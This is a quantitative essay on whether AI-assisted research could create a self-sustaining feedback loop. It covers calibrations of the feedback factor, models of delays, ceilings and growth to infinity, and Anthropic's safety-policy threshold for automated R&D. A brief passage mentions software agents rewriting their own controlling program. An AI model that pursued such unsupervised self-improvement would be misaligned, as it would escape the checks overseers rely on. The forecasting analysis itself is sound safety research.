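Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate p without relying on self-reported productivity. A laboratory can get more work from AI by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. Older estimates of how developers can trade training compute against inference compute (the compute used to run a model) imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to running roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If the laboratory spends its research budget efficiently, the share spent on inference equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the laboratory runs 1 per cent more copies. Multiplying this share by the 15 to 30 per cent gives p.

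No laboratory has published the share of its research budget that goes to inference. If it were a tenth, p would be between 0.015 and 0.03, and f between 0.10 and 0.20. If a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, inference would have to take about half of the research budget to reach the threshold. If a point is worth only 15 per cent more, even spending the whole budget on inference would fall slightly short.

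This gives a much weaker feedback loop than the fourfold uplift does. It relies on a trade-off that researchers estimated in 2023, before coding agents were in general use, by combining two studies with different tasks and models. It also assumes that laboratories spend efficiently, which is doubtful when the technology changes every few months, because a laboratory may be running far fewer copies than would be worth the money. Still, the two methods give estimates of the same quantity that differ by a factor of three to six, which is a fair indication of how uncertain it is.

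### What an f of 0.56 does to growth

The gain formula also applies to steady growth, so an f below 1 still multiplies the growth that staff and compute would produce alone. To include growth in training compute as well, let n be the growth rate of research effort from staff and compute, s the growth rate of training compute, and x the growth rate of effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. All three rates are measured in logarithms per year.

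Capability rises by k × x points a year, and this adds p × k × x to the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency then grows by

r × (n + p × k × x) = r × n + f × x.

Adding the growth in training compute gives the growth in effective compute:

x = r × n + s + f × x, so x = (r × n + s)/(1 − f).

Without feedback, x would be r × n + s. The feedback loop multiplies both x and the growth of capability by 1/(1 − f), which is about 2.3 when f = 0.56.

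Without feedback, with algorithmic efficiency tripling each year and training compute growing about 4.5-fold, capability would rise by 6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5), or about 17 ECI points a year. With an f of 0.56, the rate would eventually settle at about 39 points a year, assuming f stays constant and outside inputs keep growing at the same pace until then.

Progress at Anthropic has sped up. METR estimates that the company's scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, which is not far from 2.3, and Infobae gives METR's wider range as 1.3 to 3. If these were settled long-run multipliers, f would be 0.47, with a range of 0.23 to 0.67. But a sudden rise in uplift speeds up discovery at once, and the boost then fades as problems get harder, so a year of fast progress can come from a weaker loop than the formula implies. It can also come from a stronger loop that has not yet taken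 full effect.

Faster growth in outside inputs would also raise the pace without any change in f. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay on the METR study, reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capability. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because growth in training compute did not speed up. This does not rule out a contribution from the compute that researchers use for experiments.

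### Swapping in other published inputs

Cunningham and colleagues list several published values for the uplift and for the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Input changed | r | p | f | Long-run multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uplift of 4, efficiency triples yearly) | 1 | 0.087 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| Uplift of 2 | 1 | 0.043 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
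| Uplift of 1.4 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 1.14 | 0.087 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.10 | 0.087 | 1.18 | No finite value |

The results range from a loop that barely matters to one that has already passed the threshold, but the inputs are not interchangeable. The uplifts of 1.4 and 2 come from a survey of technical workers in general, while the uplift of 4 comes from a survey of people at one AI company. The company survey accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between two other models. If Mythos Preview was 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an uplift of 4 would give an f of 0.45.

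A larger problem is that all these uplifts describe people's own work, whereas p describes all research effort, including experiments that need compute. Correcting for this is the best-justified change to the central case. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour has a third of the weight in research effort, a fourfold uplift in labour contributes only a third as much to p, so f falls from 0.56 to 0.19 and the multiplier falls to 1.2.

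The tenfold figure fails a simple test. At 6.5 points per unit of log efficiency, tenfold progress would by itself add 6.5 × ln 10, or 15 points a year, and growth in training compute would add about 10 more. Yet the rise of 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 took more than a year. Either efficiency grows more slowly than tenfold or each unit of it adds fewer points. If the true rise was 16 points a year and efficiency really did grow tenfold, k would have to be 4.2, and f would be 0.76. Threefold progress passes the same test, since it predicts about 17 points a year. (The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, while the tenfold figure covers every stage. Researchers also dispute whether progress is the same at every scale.)

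Growth in research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose that inference accounts for 5 per cent of research spending, that its volume grows 100-fold in a year and that everything else triples. The logarithm of effort then grows by 0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 4.61, or about 1.27, instead of 1.10. If efficiency still triples, r falls to 0.86 and f to 0.49. Cunningham and colleagues kept the lower figure for effort growth partly so that both halves of the ratio would describe the same period, since their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before this surge.

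### Errors that cancel

The calibration uses the ECI twice, so an error in the index's scale cancels out and cannot change f. If Epoch had doubled every gap in the index, Opus 4.8 would be 32 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16. The research response per point would halve to 0.043, the capability response would double to 13, and their product would stay at 0.56. One can also leave the index out of the calculation. An e^(16/6.5)-fold, or 11.7-fold, increase in effective compute would produce the 16-point gain, so f is ln 4/ln 11.7 when r is 1.

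This works only if p and k come from the same scale. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's version of the index probably draws on more benchmarks than the 37 in Epoch's. On Anthropic's version, Mythos appeared to deliver about six months of progress in two, while outside estimates put the same model on Epoch's existing trend. An analyst who took the gap between two models from Anthropic's index and k from Epoch's would therefore introduce an error that doesn't cancel. An uneven scale, where a point near the top is harder to gain than one lower down, would also cause an error that doesn't cancel, because Epoch's data for k span many more models than the 16 points used for p.

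Errors in algorithmic efficiency can also cancel, in this case between r and k. Multiplying r by k gives the ECI points that better algorithms add each year, divided by the growth in research effort. So

f = p × (points a year from better algorithms)/(growth in research effort).

In the central case that is 0.087 × 7.1/1.10, or 0.56 again. Algorithmic efficiency, which nobody observes directly, no longer appears in the calculation. An analyst who overestimates its growth will get too high an r, but if the estimates have to match the observed rise in scores, k must be too low, so the product changes less than either factor. The tenfold row of the table reaches 1.18 because it changes r without adjusting k.

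### The chance that f exceeds 1

Cunningham and colleagues give no probability distribution for f. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three factors is log-normally distributed, with its central value as the median and one standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.5. The true value of r, for example, would then have about a two-thirds chance of lying between 0.67 and 1.5. This amount of uncertainty is on the low side for r and k, and on the high side for p.

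The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log f is normally distributed. Its median is ln 0.56, or −0.57. Each factor contributes a standard deviation of ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of log f is 0.41 × √3, or 0.70. The threshold, ln 1 = 0, is 0.57/0.70, or 0.82, standard deviations above the median, so the chance that f exceeds 1 is 21 per cent.

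If the errors are perfectly correlated, so that all three factors are too high or too low at once, their standard deviations add up to 0.41 × 3, or 1.22. The threshold is then only 0.47 standard deviations away, and the chance is 32 per cent. If errors in r and k offset each other exactly, only the uncertainty in p remains.

| Relation between the errors | Middle half of f | Middle half of the multiplier | Chance that f exceeds 1 |
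|---|---|---|---|
| r and k offset exactly | 0.43–0.74 | 1.7–3.9 | 8% |
| Independent | 0.35–0.90 | 1.5–10 | 21% |
| All move together | 0.25–1.28 | 1.3–no limit | 32% |

The median multiplier is 2.3 in every row, and the uncertainty in each separate factor is also the same. However, the upper end of the middle half ranges from 3.9 to no limit.

The parameters may be positively or negatively correlated. If the remaining problems in AI research resist both extra effort and extra intelligence, r and p are both low. Matching the observed rise in scores, however, pushes r and k in opposite directions. Independence is only a default assumption, and here it gives a result between those of two defensible alternatives.

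The choice of central values has a larger effect than the correlation between errors. If labour has only a third of the weight in research effort, the median f is 0.19. The chance that f exceeds 1 then drops from 21 per cent to about 1 per cent if the errors are independent, and is 8 per cent if they move together. The range from 21 to 32 per cent therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

Forethought estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop alone can sustain accelerating progress. That estimate applies once AI has fully automated AI research, whereas the calibration describes people who use AI as an assistant. Automation would probably raise p, so both estimates could be right.

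### Money as a feedback

The calibration treats compute as an outside input, but better models also attract revenue and investment, which pay for more compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that covers the technological and economic feedback loops together.

When several stocks feed one another, there is no single product to compare with 1. Take algorithmic efficiency and compute, with invented responses:

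| | 1% more efficiency | 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Change in yearly additions to efficiency | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Change in yearly additions to compute | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Neither stock could sustain acceleration alone, since a 1 per cent rise in either raises its own additions by only 0.5 per cent. But if both stocks rise by 1 per cent, the additions to each rise by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per cent, and both then grow faster than before. A table like this is a matrix, and 1.1 is its dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix multiplies the most strongly reinforced mix of changes. Davidson and colleagues show that growth accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1.

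Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to algorithmic efficiency, data and the various uses of compute, and it reduces to a sum. Leaving out data, and writing b for the proportional rise in an AI company's budget per ECI point, the condition is

f + b × k + b × k × r × (compute's share of research effort) > 1.

The middle term represents the loop in which revenue from a better model funds more training compute, and the last term represents the loop in which it funds more experiments and more AI workers. Because the terms add, the total can exceed 1 even when f alone does not. This would not be self-sustaining acceleration in the strict sense, because compute would be growing, but it would continue without anyone outside the loop driving it.

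With k at 6.5, r at 1 and compute making up two-thirds of research effort, the two economic terms add up to 10.8 × b. If f is 0.56, the total reaches 1 when each ECI point raises the budget by 4 per cent. If f is 0.19, the value consistent with labour making up the remaining third, each point must raise the budget by 7.5 per cent. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If 16 points of progress accompanied each tripling and caused all of it, b would be ln 3/16, or about 7 per cent.

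That is close to the threshold, but it is an upper estimate. Some of the revenue growth comes from customers catching up with what models could already do. Budgets depend mostly on investors, whose expectations can change independently of revenue and capability. Chip prices would also rise if the whole industry bought more, even though a single company can buy more without affecting them. Cunningham and colleagues left the larger economic loops out of their calibration for simplicity and because they expect those loops to be slower than the software loop.

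Davidson and colleagues simulated the combination with software research fully automated and 5 per cent of the work automated in other sectors. Their model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. They calibrated the model to trends in AI progress, but they assumed the full automation of software research. In their analysis, bottlenecks do not overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough.

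Software can also contain more than one loop. Better models can help researchers find ways to run models with less compute, so the same chips can support more AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total over the threshold even if the main loop falls short, but they think it is weak now. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements early, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 per 1 per cent speed-up.

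### Naam's much weaker loop

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, writing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". If strength means f, that puts f between 0.1 and 0.2. In the central calibration f is 0.56, so the loop would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger (1/0.56).

The same formula gives values in Naam's range with lower inputs. An uplift of 1.4 gives 0.14, a fourfold uplift with a one-third weight for labour gives 0.19, and the cost-share route with a tenth of spending on inference gives 0.10 to 0.20. The size of his estimate is therefore reasonable, and one can reach it without a special theory of why AI progress must slow down.

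It is less clear that Naam measures the same quantity. The calibration describes research by people with AI assistants, at the margin where their models are now. Naam asks whether even a fully autonomous AI could set off a runaway process. His follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that AIs doing all the research and coding would still face diminishing returns at every step. On that reading, his 5 to 10 describes a loop without people rather than today's f. Because p should be higher in that loop than it is today, his disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues is larger than the difference between their numbers.

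Some of his evidence also addresses a different question, whether AI can do research alone. He cites OpenAI's record of its own research tasks, in which models succeeded without help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. This shows that AI can't yet do long research projects alone, but f does not require autonomy. A model that needs constant supervision still contributes to the loop if each improvement to it makes its supervisors more productive.

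*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Naam argued, among other things, that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. METR's estimate of 1.9, published two months after his essay, weakens that argument in Anthropic's case, though the estimate rests largely on unreleased models. The same article reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their conclusion supports Naam's view that the return to research is low, which is the factor that matters most to his case.

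### Why steady progress cannot rule out an f above 1

A stable climate is evidence that f is below 1, because with a larger f any small disturbance would have grown until something outside the linear equation stopped it. The long record of fairly steady AI progress isn't similar evidence that f is below 1 for AI research now. For most of that record, models gave researchers little or no help, so p was near zero and so was f. There are less than two years of data on how strong the feedback loop has become since early 2025.

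An f above 1 could also be hard to notice. The effect of efficiency on its own growth rate is (1 − v) × (f − 1), where v is the direct effect of existing efficiency on new discoveries. If v is 0.5 and f is 1.18, the highest value in the table of inputs, the product is 0.09. When algorithmic efficiency triples, its growth rate then rises by a factor of 3^0.09, or about 10 per cent. METR's interval for the acceleration at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to reveal a change of that size. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also says that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time needed to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even with f above 1, progress could therefore look only somewhat faster than before for years.

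Cunningham and colleagues also stress that the condition describes one moment, and that f could rise above 1 for a spurt and then fall back below it if data, compute or human judgement ran short.

Two of the authors say in their note for METR that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. METR later reviewed Anthropic and found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR said that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the review and that it had no confidence in its finding.

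## How delays, deadlines and limits change the tail

The gain formula describes where growth settles if the loop runs forever under unchanged conditions, and it gives no finite value at f = 1. A forecast for a particular year requires only the speed-up by that year, which is finite even when f is 1 or somewhat higher.

### The speed-up after a given number of years

In the growth equation that Cunningham and colleagues use, growing research effort speeds up discovery and harder problems slow it down. If g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, then

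growth rate of g = u × (growth rate of research effort) − (1 − v) × g,

where u is the elasticity of discovery to research effort and v is the direct effect of existing efficiency on discovery. They apply the equation only to steady growth. The solution over time derived here is not in their paper.

Suppose outside inputs (staff and research compute) make effort grow at a constant rate n, and training compute is fixed. Without feedback, g settles at g₀ = u × n/(1 − v). At time zero AI starts to help with research, so effort now grows at n + p × k × g. Writing a for u × n, and using f = u × p × k/(1 − v), the equation becomes

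growth rate of g = a − (1 − v) × (1 − f) × g.

Let m = g/g₀ be the speed-up. Since (1 − v) × g₀ = a,

dm/dt = a × m − a × (1 − f) × m².

Substituting w = 1/m gives dw/dt = −a × w + a × (1 − f). With w = 1 at the start, the solution is w = 1 − f + f × e^(−at), and so

speed-up after T years = 1/(1 − f(1 − e^(−aT))).

The term e^(−aT) shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the formula approaches 1/(1 − f) only after a long time. One example is a = 0.5 × ln 3, where ln 3 represents outside inputs that triple each year. The 0.5 is an assumption, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio u/(1 − v) but not u itself. After two years, e^(−aT) is 1/3 and the speed-up is 1/(1 − 2f/3). The speed-up is then 1.6 at f = 0.56, 3 at f = 1 and 5 at f = 1.2, and it has no finite value when f is 1.5 or more.

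At f = 1, feedback exactly cancels the drag from harder problems. Growth in outside inputs then raises the pace of discovery every year, and the speed-up is e^(aT). This speed-up has no upper limit, but it takes five years to reach 16.

The last two columns below use the log-normal distribution of f from the calibration, with a median of 0.56 and independent errors.

| Years of feedback | Speed-up at f = 0.56 | Speed-up at f = 1 | No finite value from | Middle half of speed-ups | Chance of no finite value |
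|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | f = 2.4 | 1.2–1.6 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3 | f = 1.5 | 1.3–2.5 | 8% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 16 | f = 1.07 | 1.5–6.3 | 18% |
| Long run | 2.3 | No limit | f = 1 | 1.5–10 | 21% |

A deadline moves the heavy tail but doesn't remove it. Just below f = 1.5, the two-year speed-up climbs in the same way as the long-run gain does just below f = 1, so the mean two-year speed-up is still infinite. But f is less likely to be near 1.5 than near 1.

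The formula depends only on the product a × T, so an error in a changes the result as much as an error of the same proportion in the date. If u were 1 instead of 0.5, the speed-up after two years at f = 0.56 would be 2.0, and the threshold would fall from 1.5 to about 1.1.

Analysts who infer f from an observed acceleration also have to decide whether the multiplier has settled and, if not, when feedback began. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic illustrates this, although it refers to capability rather than algorithmic efficiency. If 1.9 is the settled long-run multiplier, f is 0.47. If feedback began two years earlier, f is 0.71, and if it began one year earlier, f is 1.12. The same observation is therefore consistent with a feedback loop well below the threshold or one above it, depending on the assumed timing.

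### Burtsev's model of a delayed loop

The derivation assumes that an improvement helps researchers at once. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) instead assumes a half-year delay.

His central quantity is a reproduction number, R, the ratio of two effects of a small advance in capability. The numerator is the extra research productivity the advance produces, which is the recursive gain (the boost that a better model could give to research) multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment. The denominator is the hardening of research, the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult. In the calibration's notation, R is u × p × k/(1 − v), so it corresponds to f. A small lead in capability grows from one development cycle to the next if R exceeds 1, and fades if it doesn't.

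To find how fast the lead grows, let h be the pace of research multiplied by its hardening, τ the delay in years and λ the growth rate of the lead. Hardening wears the lead away at rate h. The loop returns h × R, but in proportion to the lead as it stood τ years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−λτ). So

λ + h = h × R × e^(−λτ).

With no delay, λ = h × (R − 1), and faster research makes the lead grow proportionally faster. With a delay, divide both sides by h. When research is very fast, λ/h is negligible, which leaves R × e^(−λτ) = 1, or

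λ = ln R/τ.

Each cycle multiplies the lead by R, and nothing that happens during a cycle can shorten it. Suppose R is 2 and τ is half a year. If h is 0.55, as in the example above, λ is 0.37 a year with the delay and 0.55 without it. If research runs a hundred times faster, λ would be 55 a year without the delay but only 1.34 with it, just below the limit of 1.39.

Because the limiting growth rate depends on the logarithm of R, doubling R from 2 to 4, or from 4 to 8, adds the same 1.39 to it. If R is log-normal, ln R is normal, so the distribution of growth rates is symmetric. The distribution of the lead's size is still skewed, because after two years and four cycles the lead has grown by a factor of R⁴. If R is 10 per cent too high, that factor is 46 per cent too high, which is a large error but much smaller than 1/(1 − f) can produce near its threshold.

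### From 72 years to less than six months

Burtsev also assumes that research gets harder as capability approaches a ceiling. Capability runs from 0 today to 1, the most that the current research paradigm allows, and research productivity is proportional to the square of the remaining distance to 1. He uses illustrative values of 0.5 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 0.8 for superintelligence. The same effort achieves a quarter as much at 0.5 as it does today, and a twenty-fifth as much at 0.8.

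He sets the pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, which roughly matches expert surveys, and then varies only the recursive gain. The peak values of R in the table follow from his equations.

| Recursive gain | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
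| 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback shortens the interval between the two levels far more than the wait for the first, because it has longer to accumulate before the second. Crossing R = 1 produces no visible break. With a gain of 3, the interval is 60 years shorter than without feedback, even though R exceeds 1 only temporarily and falls back before AGI. A gain of 0.5 shortens it by 19 years, although R never gets near 1.

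The rows are scenarios without probabilities. Burtsev chose the gains to span different kinds of behaviour and says that no direct estimates constrain the gain, the shape of the hardening or the speed at which the loop closes. There is therefore no basis for treating the rows as equally likely, and their average is not a meaningful estimate.

His equations imply that, by the time capability reaches the AGI level, feedback multiplies research productivity by about 3.6 with a gain of 3, by 13 with a gain of 6 and by 650 with a gain of 15. The 3.6-fold increase is close to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for their own work in April 2026, though that figure does not cover research as a whole. The 650-fold increase is far larger than any that has been measured.

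The 72 years at the top of the table also depend heavily on how quickly research is assumed to get harder. If productivity fell in proportion to the headroom rather than to its square, and AGI still arrived after 24 years, the interval without feedback would be 32 years.

In the bottom row, the interval is shorter than the delay. No improvement made after AGI can feed back into research in time to help, so the whole transition depends on advances made before AGI. A half-year delay limits how often gains can compound, but successive levels of capability can still arrive less than half a year apart.

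Burtsev extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. In one example, three laboratories each have an R below 1, but the improvements they share raise the group's R above 1. The group goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three laboratories that are more secretive, even though he assumes the group puts in a fifth less effort. If laboratories learn from one another this much, an f measured inside one company is too low for the industry.

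### Growth to infinity and the time per loop

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative centres his argument on how long each loop takes. Recent economic models usually make the rate of progress proportional to capability raised to some power. If the power is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and capability reaches infinity at a finite date, a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that faster-than-exponential growth and the asymptote occur together in these models because of the choice of equation.

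He treats progress as a series of loops and calls the duration of each one its generation time. Each loop adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many loops finish before then, which requires the generation times to add up to a finite total. If the first loop takes 2 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. If the nth loop takes 1/n years, the times shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date.

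The size of each improvement hardly affects whether a system's capability reaches infinity at a finite date, as long as the improvements add up to an unlimited total. Ord compares two systems. The first multiplies its capability by an enormous and growing factor in each loop, and its nth loop takes 1/n years. The second adds only 1/n to its capability in its nth loop, which takes 1/n^1.01 years. Only the second reaches infinity at a finite date.

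Some growth is faster than exponential but remains finite at every date, unlike growth to an asymptote, which becomes infinite at a finite date. Only a narrow range of continuous equations produces this intermediate kind of growth. If progress comes in loops with a minimum length, however, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting value, and it would never become infinite.

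Generation times differ greatly between loops. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts the shortest lags in software, where the loop requires training new models, and the longest in chip production, where it requires building factories. Some software loops, such as an agent rewriting the program that controls it, take seconds. Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. In his judgement, every loop has some minimum duration, but he doesn't estimate it.

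A rule can also impose a delay. Anthropic's trial rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one would allow at most 26 loops a year. Training a large model takes longer than 14 days, so the rule would limit the pace only if AI had already greatly shortened the rest of the loop.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) build on Ord's discussion and reach the same result in a model where AI does all the research. Any fixed delay D prevents growth to infinity in finite time. In the long run, the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency multiplies by r, the return to research, in every period of length D. This is because the amount by which research has become harder at any moment has to match the effort supplied by the models of one delay earlier. With their illustrative r of 1.386 and a delay of half a year, the logarithm nearly doubles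 each year. Its growth rate is (ln r)/D, which has the same form as Burtsev's limit.

A Monte Carlo simulation with a fixed delay never returns an infinite result for a given date, but the mean of the distribution it samples from can still be infinite. If r is log-normal, the mean of efficiency is infinite, because efficiency is the exponential of a quantity that already has a long tail. The mean of the logarithm of efficiency is finite, and so is the mean in ECI points, which rise with that logarithm. ECI points are therefore the better unit for reporting a mean.

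In models where the speed-up can become infinite, the wait for that explosion can also have a heavy tail. With fixed outside inputs and no delay, Li and colleagues find that the mean wait is infinite if the strength of the loop might be only just above the threshold, even though any strength above the threshold guarantees an explosion. This tail disappears when outside inputs keep growing. The formula for the speed-up after T years then gives an explosion at T = ln(f/(f − 1))/a, which is 3.3 years at f = 1.2 and only 8.4 years at f = 1.01.

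Neither argument makes fast progress unlikely. The economic modellers whom Ord corrects mostly do not expect infinite progress either. They take the asymptote as the point where their equations fail. If each half-year loop squared a measure that began at 10, the measure would reach ten quadrillion in two years but never become infinite. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the curve.

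He also concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote, because that depends on how returns and generation times behave at levels nobody has reached. Li and colleagues address a simpler question: how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell a steady stream of discoveries from an accelerating one. For improvements of 5 per cent each and a 5 per cent error rate, their formula gives about 45, by which time efficiency has risen ninefold. With their illustrative parameters, growth without a delay reaches infinity after about 17 months, and the observer can detect the acceleration after roughly 10.

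### Ceilings

Feedback also weakens when there is little left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If kernels already achieve 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency, future work can at most double their efficiency. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists broader limits, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information in the training data. Progress could stop at any of these, well below the limits of intelligence.

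Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling to sketch one possible course of progress. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research, then faster than exponential as AI shortens the loop. When the loop cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate before levelling off. Fitting a curve to the second phase alone would give a vertical asymptote, which the later phases rule out.

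How soon a ceiling matters depends on f. In the example with tripling inputs and no delay, two years of progress raise algorithmic efficiency 9-fold without feedback, 18-fold at f = 0.56, 55-fold at f = 1 and 165-fold at f = 1.2. If there were room for only a 100-fold improvement, progress would hit the ceiling within two years for any f above about 1.12. In the log-normal distribution of f, that is 16 per cent of cases. (Published estimates of the room left in software come with the simulations of full automation.)

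A ceiling makes the mean finite but then largely determines it, as the cut-off on f did for climate sensitivity. In that distribution, 21 per cent of cases lie above f = 1, and in the long run all of them reach the ceiling. They contribute 2.1 to the mean if the ceiling limits the gain to 10, and 21 if it limits the gain to 100. The median is 2.3 either way.

Physical capacity can set a limit that rises over time. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and the available compute grows by 28 per cent a year. If eight times the compute AGI needs is available when AGI arrives, supply takes another 10 years to reach what superintelligence needs. The limit makes no difference in the scenario with a gain of 3, because the software takes nearly 12 years anyway. In the fastest scenario, it would lengthen the interval between AGI and superintelligence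 from less than half a year to 10 years. If compute tripled each year instead, supply would catch up in 2.3 years. The limit therefore lengthens only the shortest intervals, and how short they can be depends on how quickly companies can build capacity.

### What is left of the tail

A half-year delay can go into the growth equation directly. The boost from feedback then depends on the growth rate half a year earlier, and nothing returns during the first six months. Solving the equation numerically for a = 0.5 × ln 3 gives these speed-ups after two years:

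| f | Without delay | With a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | No finite value | 2.7 |
| 1.78 | No finite value | 3.4 |

Only three passes through the loop can return within two years, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1 + f + f² + f³, the first four terms of the series behind the gain formula. The threshold at 1.5 disappears because the infinite gain came from the endless passes after the third. The mean is now also finite when f is log-normal.

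The distribution of the two-year speed-up is still lopsided. An f of 1.78 is the 95th percentile of the log-normal distribution, so the 90 per cent range of the speed-up runs from 1.1 to 3.4, with a median of 1.4. By Roe and Armour's measure, the upper side of the range is nearly 7 times as long as the lower, against 4 for Roe and Baker's distribution of climate sensitivity. Part of the lopsidedness comes from f itself, which has a long upper tail even before the loop acts on it.

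A ceiling makes little difference over two years once the delay is included. Even at f = 1.78, efficiency rises only about 43-fold, below the 100-fold limit in the earlier example. Over longer periods, the speed-up levels off at 1/(1 − f) if f is below 1, with or without a delay. If f is above 1, the speed-up eventually multiplies by f every half-year, or 2.25-fold a year at f = 1.5, until something outside the loop stops it. Uncertainty about whether f exceeds 1 therefore has a limited effect on a two-year forecast, but a ten-year forecast depends mainly on whether it does and on how high the ceiling is.

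## From reported productivity gains to faster AI progress

Estimating the feedback factor requires a figure for how much AI already helps researchers. The fourfold uplift used in the calibration comes from one sentence in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on tests and risks that Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. It is the average of staff members' estimates of their own productivity uplift. Converting it into a speed-up in AI progress takes several steps, each of which adds error.

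### The survey and the twofold criterion

Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. Anthropic did not publish the exact question or the number of people who answered it. (It gave more detail about a separate survey, in which 1 of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer.)

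Anthropic had relied on small surveys before. In February 2026, 16 staff estimated their productivity uplift from Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.3 to 8 times, with a mean of 2.5. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* points out that Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about the model's research abilities mainly on those 16 people's estimates.

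The type of average matters when answers vary this much. If two people report uplifts of 2 and 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4. If they work separately and used to produce equal amounts, their combined output is now 5 times as large as before. If one must finish before the other can start, and the two stages used to take equally long, the work goes only 3.2 times as fast.

Anthropic needed to estimate how much AI speeds up progress because its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. A model crosses the policy's threshold for automated research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, not acceleration from extra staff or compute.

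Anthropic converted the fourfold uplift into a speed-up in progress using its own estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. The resulting speed-up was below 2×, and Anthropic estimated that reaching 2× would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40×. It did not publish the elasticity, but we can infer one if we assume that progress is proportional to uplift raised to a fixed power. For a 40-fold uplift to double progress, that power must be ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3, which is well below 2×.

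Anthropic also fitted one straight line to its models' earlier scores over time and another to the recent ones. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three models marked the break. This increase would have been enough to cross the threshold if AI had caused most of it. Anthropic concluded that AI had not, because it used interviews to trace the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

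Anthropic followed up on several early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. The contributions were real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

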